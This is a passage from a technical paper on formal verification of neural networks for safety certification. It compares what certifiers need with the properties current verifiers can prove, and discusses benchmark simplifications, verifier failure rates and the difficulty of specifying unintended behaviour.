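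In *"Hello AI"*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pathologists who worked with an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer what they wanted to know about it. They named its strengths and limitations, its general point of view (for example, whether it tends to be cautious in borderline cases) and what its developers had designed it to do well. A certificate that no pixel change below 2/255 alters a diagnosis would provide none of this information. It might reassure them about differences between scanners, if those differences were small enough for the certificate to cover.

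### Needs and the nearest properties

| Need | Nearest provable property | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors in the input do little harm | Local robustness or stability | Larger errors, and whether the original output was right |
| The model copes with poor conditions | Robustness to camera movement, blur or dimmer light | Conditions without a formula, such as dirt on a lens |
| The output is safe outside the ODD | A rule that requires a cautious output, or a monitor with a fallback | Conditions that no input measures |
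| The error on new inputs is small | A limit on the error throughout a region | Tasks for which nobody can compute the correct answer |
| Failures are rare | A bound on the probability of a violation | Differences between the assumed inputs and real ones |
| The whole operation is safe | A closed-loop property | Anything missing from the model of the system |
| There is no unintended behaviour | Agreement with a trusted reference for every input | Mistakes in the reference, and tasks without one |
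| The function is useful | A limit on cost, such as extra fuel | Benefits that depend on how people use the advice |
| People can understand the output | None in common use | Nearly everything |
| The data is complete and correct | None, because the need concerns the data | Everything, though ordinary checks can help |

### Are the tools too weak?

The gaps may exist because verifiers cannot yet handle the networks and properties that users care about. Several benchmarks support this explanation, because their proposers simplified the real task to make it verifiable. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network that takes 52 × 52 pixel images as input. The database benchmark replaces a tree of networks with a single one, because existing tools could not easily handle the step that chooses between networks. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small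 network approximates the equations of motion, so a proof of stability applies to that approximation and not to the aircraft.

Verifiers can fail to decide even standard robustness problems. In one new benchmark, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six image classifiers that were trained to be easy to certify. It failed to decide 2,994 of the problems, or 5%, and the share reached 14% for one network. For closed-loop properties, the 2026 competition (Sasaki and colleagues) had only four tools and 12 benchmarks.

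Better tools would help with all of this, and they are improving quickly. Two developers using an AI coding tool built a verifier in two months that came close to the best in the world. But the 94% success rate on the regular track is weak evidence that most of the work is done, because the benchmarks contain problems that proposers simplified and tool developers voted for.

### Are the needs a different kind of thing?

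The other explanation is that much of what certifiers ask for is not an input-output property. Unintended behaviour is the hardest example. In ordinary software, engineers look for it partly by measuring which lines of code their tests run. If a line disconnects the autopilot at exactly 31,337 feet, no normal test will run it, and the measurement will show that it was missed. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this method fails for neural networks because every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

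Verifying rules one at a time does not fully replace it. Collins Aerospace calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. Each proved rule does exclude some bad behaviour, but somebody must have thought of that behaviour first. To exclude all of it, engineers would need to prove

for all x in the ODD, f(x) is in R(x),

where R(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for x. This is an input-output property, so the need does have the right form. The difficulty is that R is a complete specification, which engineers often cannot write.

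The answer therefore depends on the task. For the cruise-level adviser, the original algorithm and a fuel model define R, and a good enough verifier could prove that the network has no unintended behaviour within its operating conditions. The same is true of ACAS Xu, if engineers trust the original table and agree on how far a network may depart from it. For a pedestrian detector, nobody can write R for every image, so even a perfect verifier would have no complete specification to check the network against.

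The FAA defines "unintended behaviour" as the output when an input is outside the ODD, which makes part of the problem easier. If the inputs are a few numbers with fixed limits, an engineer can require a cautious output everywhere beyond those limits, and existing tools can check that requirement. A certifier who uses the term for any surprising output inside the ODD would learn little from the result. Applicants need to find out which meaning the regulator uses before they choose a property.

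Weak tools seem to be the main obstacle for small networks that replace a known calculation, whereas missing specifications seem to be the main obstacle for perception. A verifier that could instantly decide any formula about a network of any size would remove most of the difficulty with small input errors, camera movement and blur. It would also settle whether a closed-loop system is safe, if engineers can model the system accurately, and how large the error is on new inputs, if the task has a trusted reference. But it would not supply the real distribution of inputs, a definition of a pedestrian, complete data or an explanation that a pilot can use.

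Neither explanation fully accounts for the choice of benchmarks. Tools can already check many rules with numerical inputs, such as a limit on altitude or a cautious output outside the operational design domain (ODD), but few people outside the verification community have proposed any. The Collins bearing benchmark shows that a company can propose such rules without waiting for better tools.
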